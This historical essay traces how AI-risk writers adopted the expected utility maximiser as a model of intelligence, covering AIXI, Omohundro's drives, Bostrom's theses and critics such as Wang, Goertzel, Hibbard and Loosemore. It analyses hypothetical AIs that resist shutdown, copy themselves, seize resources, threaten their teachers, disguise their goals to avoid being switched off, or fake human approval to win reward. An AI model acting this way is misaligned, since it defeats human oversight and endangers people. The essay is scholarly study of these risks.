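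In February 2001, Hanson raised a different objection in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, which was that arguments about exploitation apply to groups as much as to individuals. Suppose one villager would sell a bicycle for $40 and another would pay $80 for it. An outsider who buys it for $50 and sells it for $70 makes $20 because the village has no single price for bicycles. If exploitation were a serious danger, the villagers ought to merge their preferences and credences until they acted like one rational agent. But the trades leave each villager $10 better off, and many towns work hard to attract businesses that "exploit" them in this way.

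Hanson concluded that avoiding exploitation can't be the main reason to be rational. Groups tolerate a lot of inconsistency because removing it is more trouble than it is worth, and he thought the same might be true inside a single brain. He suspected that people demand consistency from individuals because it is a sign of mental ability, which people evolved to show off to potential mates.

Both villagers gain from the bicycle sale, whereas the agent in the table gains nothing from its trades, so the sale isn't quite a money pump. A committee is a closer parallel. Suppose its three members rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority would approve every trade in the table. Such committees exist, but it is hard to think of one that lost its budget this way. They keep minutes and refuse to reopen settled questions.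 This supports Hanson, because it suggests that an agent with inconsistent preferences can easily protect itself without becoming a utility maximiser.

Hanson's essay also makes it hard to say what counts as one agent. Most people expect a person to reason from the same prior at thirty as at twenty, because the older self developed from the younger. Hanson pointed out that children develop from their parents too, so by the same reasoning everyone with a common ancestor should share a prior.

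### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter made utility part of his account of intelligence, so he didn't need the money pump. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he wrote that most if not all known aspects of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function. If the designer knows how the environment behaves, they can use decision theory to find the best action. The designer usually doesn't know, so the agent needs a prior over all the ways the environment might behave. Hutter took one from Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where AI began as a field.

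Solomonoff gave each computer program a prior equal to the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of 10 bits has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and a particular program of 20 bits has a prior of about one in a million. His procedure for predicting a sequence, called Solomonoff induction, keeps every program whose output matches the data so far and weights its prediction by its prior. A program that prints 1s for ever can be very short, while a program that prints a thousand 1s and then a 0 has a lower prior because it is longer, as it has to store the number 1,000. After a thousand 1s, Solomonoff induction therefore predicts another 1. The procedure formalises Ockham's razor, though it never discards a complicated hypothesis that fits the data.

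Hutter combined this prior with expected utility in an agent he called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave the whole design in one line, which is easier to read as two:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × w

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that gives the output o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ for the actions a₁ … aₘ

In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until its last cycle, m. The weight w is Solomonoff's prior for one complete history of observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The bracket is the reward still to come. The sums average this reward over all possible futures that fit what AIXI has already seen, and each max picks the best action for that cycle given what AIXI will have seen by then.

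Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs still fit its experience, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program's prior is four times the longer one's, so AIXI gives them credences of 80% and 20%. If the shorter program is right, pressing the left button earns a reward of 1 and pressing the right button earns nothing. If the longer one is right, the left button earns nothing and the right button earns 10. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 2 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button, even though it will probably earn nothing.

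Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out in general which other programs will ever produce a matching output. Hutter designed a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but for programs of up to 1,000 bits it would take about 10³⁰¹ times as long as running a single program. A much cruder approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules in advance.

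Hutter thought AIXI's great advantage was completeness. Bayesian statistics doesn't tell you which prior to use, so he supplied one that covers every computable environment. Jaynes had also wanted a rule for choosing priors. But Hutter's prior depends on the length of programs, which varies with the computer that runs them. If it takes 100 bits to translate between two machines' languages, the prior probabilities of the same hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Enough data will bring them into agreement, but until then two reasoners with the same information can disagree widely, which Jaynes's theory doesn't allow.

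Hutter also considered how a robot controlled by AIXI might behave. He thought it would probably improve itself and might make copies of itself if they served its goals. It might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. It probably wouldn't tamper with its own reward system, as a drug addict does, because doing so would make it die early and lose later reward.

These predictions all depend on the robot maximising its future reward. Hutter and his student Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to do well in many environments and measured success by reward, so AIXI is the most intelligent agent by definition. The theory is a good guide to what a perfect reward maximiser would do, but not to whether the machines engineers build will resemble one.

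### Looking for Bayes in every mind

In an early 2008 blog post called "Searching for Bayes-Structure", Yudkowsky argued that every process that finds the truth has a Bayesian structure somewhere, however well disguised. He compared arriving at true beliefs without evidence to a glass of warm water turning itself into ice cubes and electricity. His argument used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Suppose some objects could be in any of 1,024 equally likely arrangements. A mind that starts out ignorant and ends up knowing the real arrangement has gained 10 bits of mutual information. To gain them, it must have met some evidence and changed its beliefs at least roughly in the direction that Bayes' rule requires.

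This shows that knowledge requires evidence, but it doesn't show much about how minds work. A mercury thermometer also gains information about the temperature of a room, and nobody would say it has a prior. If a thermometer has Bayesian structure, an engineer learns very little from hearing that a future AI will have it too.

The argument also covers only belief. One of Yudkowsky's readers noticed that it left out the other half of thinking, changing the world to achieve goals. He suggested that with unlimited computing power, one could solve this half by choosing whatever had the highest expected utility, which he took to be AIXI's method. Yudkowsky had a similar view. By 2011 he was describing ideal rationality as using Bayes' theorem to change beliefs, Solomonoff induction to choose priors and expected utility to choose actions.

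His best-known warning about AI from this period, in his 2008 book chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", uses much less theory. He described a powerful AI as an optimisation process, something that steers the future towards a small set of outcomes from a vast number of possible ones. He wrote that such an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but could use your atoms for something else. For this to be true, the AI has to be very good at achieving its aims, and those aims have to give your survival no weight, but the AI doesn't have to satisfy the four axioms.

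### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, explained why an AI might come to satisfy them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless the designers counteract them. He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) began with a robot that only wants to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

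His argument starts with a machine that can improve itself by rewriting its own software. A better algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence, but a change that accidentally alters its goals will do lasting damage by its present standards. The machine therefore has reason to study itself closely and to state its goals clearly. If it wants to play both chess and draughts, it also has to decide how much each is worth, and a utility function records such decisions.

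Omohundro then turned to what he called the expected utility theorem, which he credited to von Neumann and later economists such as Robert Aumann. According to the theorem, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, using credences that it updates by Bayes' rule, or others can exploit it. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and petrol driving in circles.

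Economists had long made similar arguments about people. Omohundro added that competitors and natural selection can remove only weaknesses that someone is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI can search its own design for weaknesses nobody has found yet. If it keeps removing them, it eventually becomes the rational agent of economic theory.

This partly answers Hanson, whose villagers can't rewrite themselves. But Omohundro added that the AI would do this only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and Hanson had argued that it often is. Omohundro also noted that an agent made of many parts can be irrational as a whole because each part is rational in its own way, as in the committee. Such an AI could give up its circular preferences, or it could adopt the committee's rule against reopening old questions, which might take fewer resources.

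Some of the drives depend on the theorem more than others. Self-protection hardly depends on it. A robot that has been switched off cannot play chess, so any machine that plans ahead to play chess has a reason to stay on.

An AI has a drive to acquire resources only if more resources would help it achieve its goal. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, but LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A robot whose only goal was to play one game a day would also soon have all the resources it needed, unless it aimed to make it as certain as possible that the game would be played.

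A machine has reason to protect its goals only if it judges the future by the goals it has now. Yudkowsky assumed such a machine in his example of an AI that stops its programmers from deleting one of its three goals. He also worried that an AI might change its utility function by mistake, because it would then no longer want to change it back.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An AI's utility might depend on the contents of its own utility function, or the function might take up too much storage. Carl Shulman suggested the third, that an AI in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show it to its enemies so that they would believe its threats.

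An AI might also change its goal to reassure people. Suppose it cares only about paperclips and would make a million of them if nobody interfered. But its programmers can read its goals, and there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off if it keeps this one, so it can expect to make only 100,000. If it rewrites itself to divide its efforts equally between paperclips and what the programmers want, they will leave it running and it will make 500,000. An expected utility maximiser would therefore change its own goal. Yudkowsky's AI of 2001 was meant to be another exception. Because it was unsure what its goals should be, it had a reason to let its programmers correct them. Maximising expected utility is therefore not enough to make an AI preserve its goals. The AI must also be sure of them, and other people must not be able to read them and act on what they find.

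In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI can't be confident of winning. Suppose an AI assigns a utility of 1 to controlling everything, 0 to defeat and 0.3 to cooperating with people. If it maximises expected utility, it will cooperate when its chance of winning is 10% and fight when its chance is 90%. The assumption of expected utility therefore makes a moderately powerful AI look safer, but not a very powerful one.

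### Bostrom's agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In 2003, before Omohundro's paper, he had described a superintelligent AI that turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) he separated two claims that people often conflated. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Among these he listed preserving themselves, keeping their final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring more resources.

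Neither thesis depends on the axioms. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill in finding means to ends, so the orthogonality thesis is mainly the claim that this skill doesn't bring good ends with it. Mark Waser, for example, had argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Instrumental convergence requires agents that plan, but they can be somewhat inconsistent. For example, a person with circular preferences about cities still has good reason to want money. Bostrom therefore made Omohundro's conclusions less dependent on the claim that every advanced AI will become a rational economic agent.

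The full model appeared again near the beginning of *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom described an ideal Bayesian agent. The agent starts with a prior that favours simpler worlds, updates it by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom said no real machine could do all the calculations, and suggested seeing AI as a search for shortcuts that approximate this ideal.

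One of his later examples depends entirely on this model. In it, a paperclip AI is dangerous even if it is asked for only a million paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if it has made at least a million and 0 otherwise. After making and counting them, it is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded, but it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. If converting the rest of the Earth into checking equipment would raise its credence to 99.99999%, it would do so, because its expected utility would rise by 0.0000009 and nothing else adds to its utility.

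The example works because a good Bayesian never becomes completely certain of a matter of fact. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, followed the same rule. According to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We*, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new evidence.

The AI also has to be a strict maximiser that cares about nothing else. If leaving people alone were worth even 0.00001 to it, it would stop checking. It could also stop if it were content with a 95% chance of success. Economists call such agents satisficers. Bostrom warned that they might still choose a drastic plan, since it would also give at least a 95% chance. He was right, but a satisficer has no particular reason to prefer a drastic plan to a modest one. Of all the conclusions in this literature,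 the prediction that a limited goal leads to disaster depends most on the utility assumption.

### What came from Jaynes

The main contributors to this picture of AI rarely mention Jaynes, which people who blame or credit him for it have to explain. Hutter's 2000 paper lists 44 references, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, Solomonoff's papers and Cheeseman's defence of probability, but nothing by Jaynes. Hutter did cite Jaynes in 2012, on induction. Cheeseman had drawn on Jaynes, but this indirect connection concerns beliefs. Omohundro credited economists for the theorem. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, discusses the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, and says that Omohundro and Yudkowsky inspired the argument.

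AI researchers could also find expected utility theory in their own textbook, without going to economics. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which soon became the standard introduction to the field. It presents AI as the design of rational agents, and its chapter on simple decisions includes the axioms of utility and a money pump. A student who had never heard of Jaynes could learn in one course that an intelligent machine should update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility. Hutter cited the book for his general framework. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) treats expected utility as something economics can offer AI.

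Good was a Bayesian who recommended maximising expected utility as early as 1952. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity, and reasoned that it could therefore design machines better than itself. Writers on AI risk have repeated this argument ever since, but it uses neither probability nor utility. To explain how one might build the machine, Good used a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning and memory.

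Good (1986), in *Ethical machines*, later connected the two subjects by suggesting that an ultraintelligent machine might settle moral questions by maximising expected utility. It would have to compare one person's utility with another's and decide how much future generations count. Good proposed maximising expected utility as a way to make the machine ethical, whereas Omohundro thought machines would come to do it whether or not anyone wanted them to.

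Jaynes's influence is easiest to see in Yudkowsky, who had learned from him to treat probability theory as a law. The money pump argument has a similar form to Cox's theorem, in that both set out a few requirements of consistency and a bad consequence of rejecting them. Someone who already believes there is only one consistent way to reason will easily accept that there is only one consistent way to choose. The LessWrong Wiki lists Cox's theorem under "See also" on its page about AI drives, although the theorem is only about beliefs. But Jaynes's influence is hard to separate from that of the textbooks, which taught the same two ideas together.

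Jaynes himself trusted the theory's treatment of probability much more than its treatment of utility. He had principles for turning information into probabilities, at least in simple cases, but none for deciding what anyone should want. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) took the loss function as given and tried to repair the other input to a decision, the prior. (A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so that lower scores are better.) He looked at loss functions more closely in the decision theory chapters of *Probability Theory* and found them less firmly grounded than priors. He thought the statisticians of the 1950s had got this backwards when they worried about priors and took loss functions for granted.

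When Jaynes wrote about AI, he left that decision to people. One of Cheeseman's critics had complained that Bayesian methods don't specify which hypotheses a machine should create. Jaynes compared this to criticising a computer because it doesn't push its own buttons. He wrote that people have to tell it which problem to solve, and asked, "would anybody want it otherwise?"

Jaynes also pictured goals differently from later writers on AI risk. *We are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions*, a LessWrong post, discusses his claim that people with similar loss functions come into conflict, while people with different ones get along. This is reasonable if he was thinking of things like hunger. Two hungry people may fight over a loaf, but a baker who wants money and a customer who wants bread can trade. The claim is wrong for paperclip maximisers, which don't care who makes the paperclips.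 Two of them would be natural allies, and both would be dangerous to anyone who wanted something else. The post calls Jaynes's view "silly", but one commenter objected that he was writing only about human beings. The title of his section, "Loss functions in human society", supports that objection.

The same discussion includes a passage from the first chapter of Jaynes's book, where he introduces the robot. He wrote that computers don't get bored, become confused by emotion, or pursue hidden motives opposed to ours. He thought this made them "safer agents than men" for some tasks.

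## AI researchers who rejected the Bayesian ideal, 2001 to 2012

While writers on AI risk were adopting the expected utility maximiser as their model of an intelligent machine, several researchers on the same mailing lists were trying to build machines with general intelligence and wanted a different model. Pei Wang thought probability theory was the wrong mathematics for a mind that knows little and has to answer quickly. Ben Goertzel used probability heavily but denied that every other method should be judged against it. Richard Loosemore doubted that judging probabilities is a large part of thinking. Bill Hibbard did not object to Bayes' rule, but he rejected the kind of proof that Yudkowsky wanted for Friendly AI.

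### Wang's two numbers

Wang, a computer scientist, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A real mind has limited processing power, often has to answer before it has finished thinking, and meets questions and evidence that nobody foresaw. Jaynes's robot has none of these limitations. Wang concluded that the robot solves a different problem from the one real minds face, so real minds have no particular reason to imitate it.

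He called his own program NARS, for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, because it has no axioms about the world that experience can't overturn. Bartley had asked much the same of people. NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. Suppose it has seen four ravens and three were black. Its belief that ravens are black then has these values:

frequency = 3/4 = 0.75

confidence = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

The 1 in the second formula is a constant that sets how far ahead the system looks, in this case to one more raven. That raven would change the frequency to either 3/5 or 4/5. The gap between them is 0.2, which is 1 minus the confidence. A larger sample can have the same frequency but be much harder to shift:

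| Black ravens | Frequency | Confidence | Frequency after one more raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 or 0.8 |
| 300 of 400 | 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.748 or 0.751 |

Wang (2004), in *The limitation of Bayesianism*, argued that a system that has to revise its beliefs needs more than a single probability for each one. Suppose NARS, Wang's reasoning system, has one belief based on 4 ravens, of which 3 were black, and another based on 16 other ravens, of which 8 were black. It can pool the two samples to get 11 black ravens out of 20, a frequency of 0.55 and a confidence of 0.95. A program that had stored only the probabilities 0.75 and 0.5 would lack the sample sizes needed to weight them.

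Bayesians reply that they can store a whole distribution over the possible shares of black ravens, not only the single number 0.75. If every share is equally likely beforehand, three black ravens in four give an estimate of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and 300 in 400 give 0.749 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The width of the distribution serves the same purpose as Wang's second number. The two approaches are closer than their dispute suggests. Across all priors that carry as much weight as one observation, the Bayesian estimates after three black ravens in four range from 0.6 to 0.8, exactly as in the table.

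Wang had a better argument, and the distribution doesn't solve the problem it raises. He distinguished the explicit condition of a probability, the E in P(H | E), from its implicit condition, which is everything the system took for granted when it assigned its probabilities. The system can use Bayes' rule to update when E turns out to be true, but only if it had already considered E. Suppose a system with no concept of a jackdaw learns that some of the "ravens" were jackdaws. Jaynes's robot would have allowed for this from the start, but a real program can't allow for everything, so somebody has to rebuild its model, and Bayes' rule provides no method for doing that. Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when he pointed out that nobody can list all the rivals to Newton's theory.

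NARS is flexible, but it can be inconsistent. It also reasons in chains, for example from "ravens are birds" and "birds fly" to "ravens fly", and Wang designed the formulas for these steps instead of deriving them from probability theory. Two chains can therefore reach different answers to the same question. NARS may hold both answers until it detects the conflict. It then pools them if they rest on separate evidence, and otherwise keeps the one with higher confidence. This violates Jaynes's requirement that two valid routes give the same answer. Wang accepted that because a system with limited time can't check every route. But giving up the requirement also meant giving up Cox's theorem as a justification, so the case for NARS had to rest on how well it worked, and in these years it worked only on small problems.

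### Goertzel's toolbox

Goertzel had employed Wang at his company Webmind in the late 1990s and knew NARS well. He liked the idea of recording how much evidence a belief has, but wanted to bring it back into probability theory. He and his colleagues did this in Probabilistic Logic Networks, a system they described in a 2008 book. Each belief in the system has an interval of probabilities and a figure for how likely the estimate is to stay inside it as new evidence arrives. If every proportion of black ravens is equally likely beforehand, seeing three black ravens out of four gives about a 90% chance that the estimate will be between 0.5 and 0.875 after ten more ravens. After 300 out of 400, ten more ravens could move the estimate only within the range 0.731 to 0.755.

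This logic was one part of OpenCog, Goertzel's design for a general AI. Another part wrote small programs, with a preference for short ones that he took from Solomonoff induction. He expected to teach the finished system much as parents teach a child. In early 2012, when he thought the design was about half implemented, he discussed it in a long written dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. He conceded that his logic should probably be called Bayesian, but said he didn't "venerate" probabilistic reasoning and used it alongside other methods with their own strengths.

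Muehlhauser asked whether Goertzel had any reason to reject the laws of logic, probability and decision theory. Goertzel answered that Cox's theorem requires every route to a conclusion to give the same estimate, which only a mind with unlimited computing power could manage. Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal for finite beings to approximate, and that science works better than faith because it approximates the ideal better. Goertzel then asked how anyone knew what a good approximation was. No theorem identifies the best way to reason with very limited resources, so he thought it was an act of faith to believe that one should use the rules of probability anyway.

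Goertzel was right that following the rules more closely doesn't guarantee better answers. Suppose the medical test that raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 9% comes back positive, and the hospital files the result twice. A simple program that treats the two reports as independent will calculate a probability of 49%. Its numbers all obey the rules of probability, yet a cruder program that always ignored the second report would do better. Muehlhauser could answer that probability theory also explains the mistake, since the reports weren't independent. So the theory is useful for diagnosing a failed approximation, but it doesn't determine in advance which approximation to build.

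Muehlhauser had the stronger argument in another exchange. Goertzel said that current science deals badly with consciousness, ethics and psychic phenomena such as precognition, which he strongly suspected were real. Muehlhauser asked whether Bayes' theorem stops being true when the evidence concerns precognition. Goertzel replied that psychic effects might depend on the wider context of an experiment in ways that nobody knows how to control. But a believer can use this to excuse any failed experiment, an objection that Popper and Yudkowsky would both have made. A pluralist needs some way to decide when a method has failed, and Goertzel's advice to balance analysis with intuition doesn't provide one.

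### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel published the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The Scary Idea was that any advanced AI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. Goertzel had a personal reason to object, because the institute's supporters were commenting on his blog that it had proved his OpenCog project would kill everyone if it worked.

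Goertzel said that when he asked people at MIRI for their argument, they told him that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never be friendly to people. He answered that nobody was proposing to pick one at random. He wanted to build a mind roughly like a human one, give it goals that looked friendly, and raise it with care. They would then fall back on saying the risk wasn't zero and it was better to be safe than sorry. He thought it dishonest to state the strong claim confidently and defend only the weak one.

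The argument does not depend on the random mind, which is a poor model of something that engineers design on purpose. Yudkowsky had worried since 2001 that programmers who chose an AI's goals deliberately would still get them slightly wrong. Neither side knew how small a mistake would have to be to do no harm. Muehlhauser conceded in March 2012 that the Scary Idea was a common view at MIRI and that nobody had published a formal argument for it that was clear enough to satisfy him. He promised to write up his conclusions once he had worked the argument out.

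The two men also disagreed about Omohundro's claim that advanced AIs of almost any design would try to protect themselves and their goals. Goertzel thought the claim depended on evolution, so it would hold only if many AIs competed for resources. He had misread Omohundro, who argued that a single machine would find and remove its own weaknesses even without competition.

Goertzel made a more serious objection when he and Muehlhauser discussed an AI whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such an AI would be unlikely to change its goal, because doing so would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel doubted that anyone could build it. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he thought a real intelligence might have to run partly on implicit processes, which he called "unconscious". As these processes interacted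 with the world, the system's goals might drift, and he suspected they would drift away from stupid ones.

The first half of this is plausible, and it challenges the assumption, which Omohundro's argument needs, that the machine judges its own future by a definite goal. The second half is only a hope, because if goals can drift, they can drift away from the friendly ones Goertzel planned to teach. He acknowledged that he had no rigorous argument and called his view an intuition, then pointed out that MIRI had no such argument either. The published dialogue ends just as the two men turn to Omohundro's paper.

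### Smiles and smiley faces

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought people could make AI safe by teaching it to love them. In 2001 he proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then permanently building the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Those machines would learn to do whatever makes people happy. He called this reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and repeats whatever earns a reward.

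Yudkowsky used the proposal in a book chapter as an example of technical failure. He compared it to a well-known story, probably a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks happened to show cloudy days, so the network learned to detect clouds. He suggested that an AI trained on smiling faces might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected on several mailing lists in June 2006. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

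In his reply of 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as people would like. Even a simple program can tell a picture of a smiley from one of a face. Suppose its training examples include three smiles, marked as good, and some dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. Later it meets its first smiley. One rule that fits all the examples counts smileys as smiles, and another doesn't. Nothing in the new picture shows which rule the programmers had in mind, so greater intelligence won't reveal it. "You cannot throw computing power at this problem," he wrote. He used Jaynes's phrase "mind projection fallacy" for the belief that the right classification is a property of the picture.

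Yudkowsky had already explained in his first reply, on 6 June, why the programmers might not get a chance to correct the error. A young AI can't cover the galaxy with smileys, so it never does anything that people would punish. Once it can, the huge number of molecular smileys far outweighs people's frowns.

Hibbard answered on 15 June that reinforcement learning is a general framework, and that Yudkowsky had criticised it for the faults of one crude algorithm. He also pointed out that people mostly agree about how to classify things, which lets them understand one another. An AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do, and people agree overwhelmingly that a molecular smiley is not a human being. Hibbard had given up the fixed values of 2001. In his 2004 version, one part of the AI keeps learning what human happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward,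 and another part learns to bring it about.

This is the best argument on Hibbard's side, because it explains where the missing information could come from. Three smiles don't settle what to do about smileys, but people can keep answering questions as new cases turn up. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this reply, suggesting that an AI rewarded when people agree with it might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" The AI could know that no human would count the speakers as agreement and still build them if they set off its reward. Hibbard showed how an AI might learn what people mean, but not how to make it care. Another weakness of his 2004 design is that the AI itself decides who counts as a person. If it mistook the speakers for people, their agreement would confirm the mistake.

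Hibbard also suggested ways to keep a goal of happiness from going wrong. The AI should count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill miserable people. It should average happiness over people, so that it doesn't try to create more of them, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Hibbard didn't believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever. He argued that good learning systems depend on random mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas", which are hard to combine with proof. He thought a design more likely to be friendly was about the best anyone could achieve.

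Hibbard's own framework was about as ambitious as Bayesianism. He described both evolution and the scientific method as reinforcement learning, since experiments reward some theories and not others. This framework is too broad to help an engineer much, as is the Bayesian structure that Yudkowsky would soon find in every mind.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard handled the exchange fairly well. Yudkowsky insisted on quoting the 2001 paper because he found its explanation clearer, though Hibbard had partly disowned it. But Yudkowsky offered a footnote mentioning the newer proposal and a link to Hibbard's reply.

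### Linda the bank teller

Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, attacked the psychology that had helped persuade Yudkowsky of Bayesianism. In one of their best-known experiments, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an imaginary woman named Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 88 students to rank eight statements about her by probability. Yudkowsky (2006) reported in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* that 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". When the psychologists gave another 142 students only these two statements, 85% chose the longer one as more probable.

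Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake of thinking otherwise the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky thought it mattered for predictions about the future, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. In one study, a group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group, asked about a break in relations together with a Russian invasion of Poland, gave significantly higher probabilities.

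Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, a message to SL4 of 3 May, argued that the students had sensibly answered a different question. In ordinary conversation, people who hear the two options together assume that the speaker intends a contrast. They take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, and the longer statement may well be more probable than that. Anyone who wanted to ask the logician's question would add that Linda might or might not be a feminist. Loosemore concluded that the mechanisms behind such answers are more useful in life than strictly calculating probabilities, and that researchers who think the human mind is badly designed may overlook them.

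Psychologists also took this hypothesis seriously. *Individual Differences in Reasoning*, a psychology article, lists "a different construal of the task by the subject" among four explanations on which people remain largely rational. Tversky and Kahneman had tried almost the same wording that Loosemore recommended. When the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, the share of students who made the error fell from 85% to 57%. Misreading therefore explains part of the result, but most students still got it wrong. In 1988, the psychologist Klaus Fiedler found that only about a fifth made the error when he asked how many of 100 women like Linda each statement would fit.

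Loosemore needed another explanation for experiments like the one with the forecasters, where each group saw only one of the options and couldn't compare them. In a similar study, students gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than other students gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Loosemore suggested that the second group hadn't thought of earthquakes. That may be true, but it explains how the error happens and doesn't show that there was none. He said this was only a possible explanation, which someone would have to test.

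Yudkowsky's best evidence was an experiment with money at stake. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone will roll it 20 times. You choose one of three sequences and win $25 if it appears:

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

Of 125 students, 65% bet on the second sequence, which is the first with a G in front. Whenever the second appears, the first appears too. The first has about a 12.5% chance of appearing and the second about 8%. The students presumably preferred the second because it has the largest share of greens and so looks most like the die. The instructions specified exactly what wins, which rules out the explanation that students took the first sequence to mean "and no G before it".

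The argument resumed in August. Loosemore reported that he had tried the dice problem himself and chosen the second sequence, which he attributed partly to haste and partly to not noticing that the first sequence was shorter. He also said that whatever had misled him might be part of a powerful way of thinking that the mind couldn't do without. On this point he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they thought. Yudkowsky replied on 25 August that Loosemore had just described the standard result and its standard interpretation. Psychologists already held that people use shortcuts which often work well, and that the errors reveal what the shortcuts are.

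Yudkowsky and Loosemore argued as if they disagreed about everything. Yudkowsky called Loosemore "rather ignorant" and rudely told him to read the manual. Loosemore, who had suggested in May that people with Yudkowsky's outlook might be unable to face evidence against it, now listed psychologists who he said agreed with him, including Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names on the list, found no papers on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore didn't know which field he was talking about. But Oaksford and Chater were relevant, because they were well known for arguing that people who fail laboratory tests of logic are often reasoning sensibly about a different problem. They were also awkward allies for Loosemore, because by "sensibly" they meant in accordance with Bayesian probability.

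On 26 August Loosemore reposted his old messages in a numbered series. Part nine of *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) repeats the argument about Linda under a new title. He also offered, by his own account, to accept the verdict of any outside expert. Before the end of the month Yudkowsky had accused him of misrepresenting his expertise, removed him from the list and told the other members to drop the subject. People can easily forget or misread a famous experiment during a quarrel, so Loosemore's mistakes were weak evidence of dishonesty.

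Members who recalled the dispute in 2012 disagreed about who had been right, but even one who sided with Yudkowsky on the science thought the ban was disproportionate. Another remembered that traffic on SL4 fell for months and that many people moved to a new list run by Goertzel. Loosemore said that MIRI's supporters had been bringing up the ban against him ever since, and called the institute "cult-like". His case shows that Yudkowsky used his control of the list against an opponent in a dispute he was part of, but not that he silenced critics in general. Hibbard had attacked Yudkowsky on the same list two months earlier and was offered a footnote, and Goertzel later served as MIRI's director of research.

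The quarrel also drew attention away from Loosemore's own ideas about AI. He thought a machine driven by a single utility function would probably be too unstable to become intelligent, so the machines MIRI feared would never exist. He wanted to motivate an AI through many weak constraints acting together, so that no single error could control its behaviour. He said only that such a system "might" be stable and safe, and he hadn't built one.

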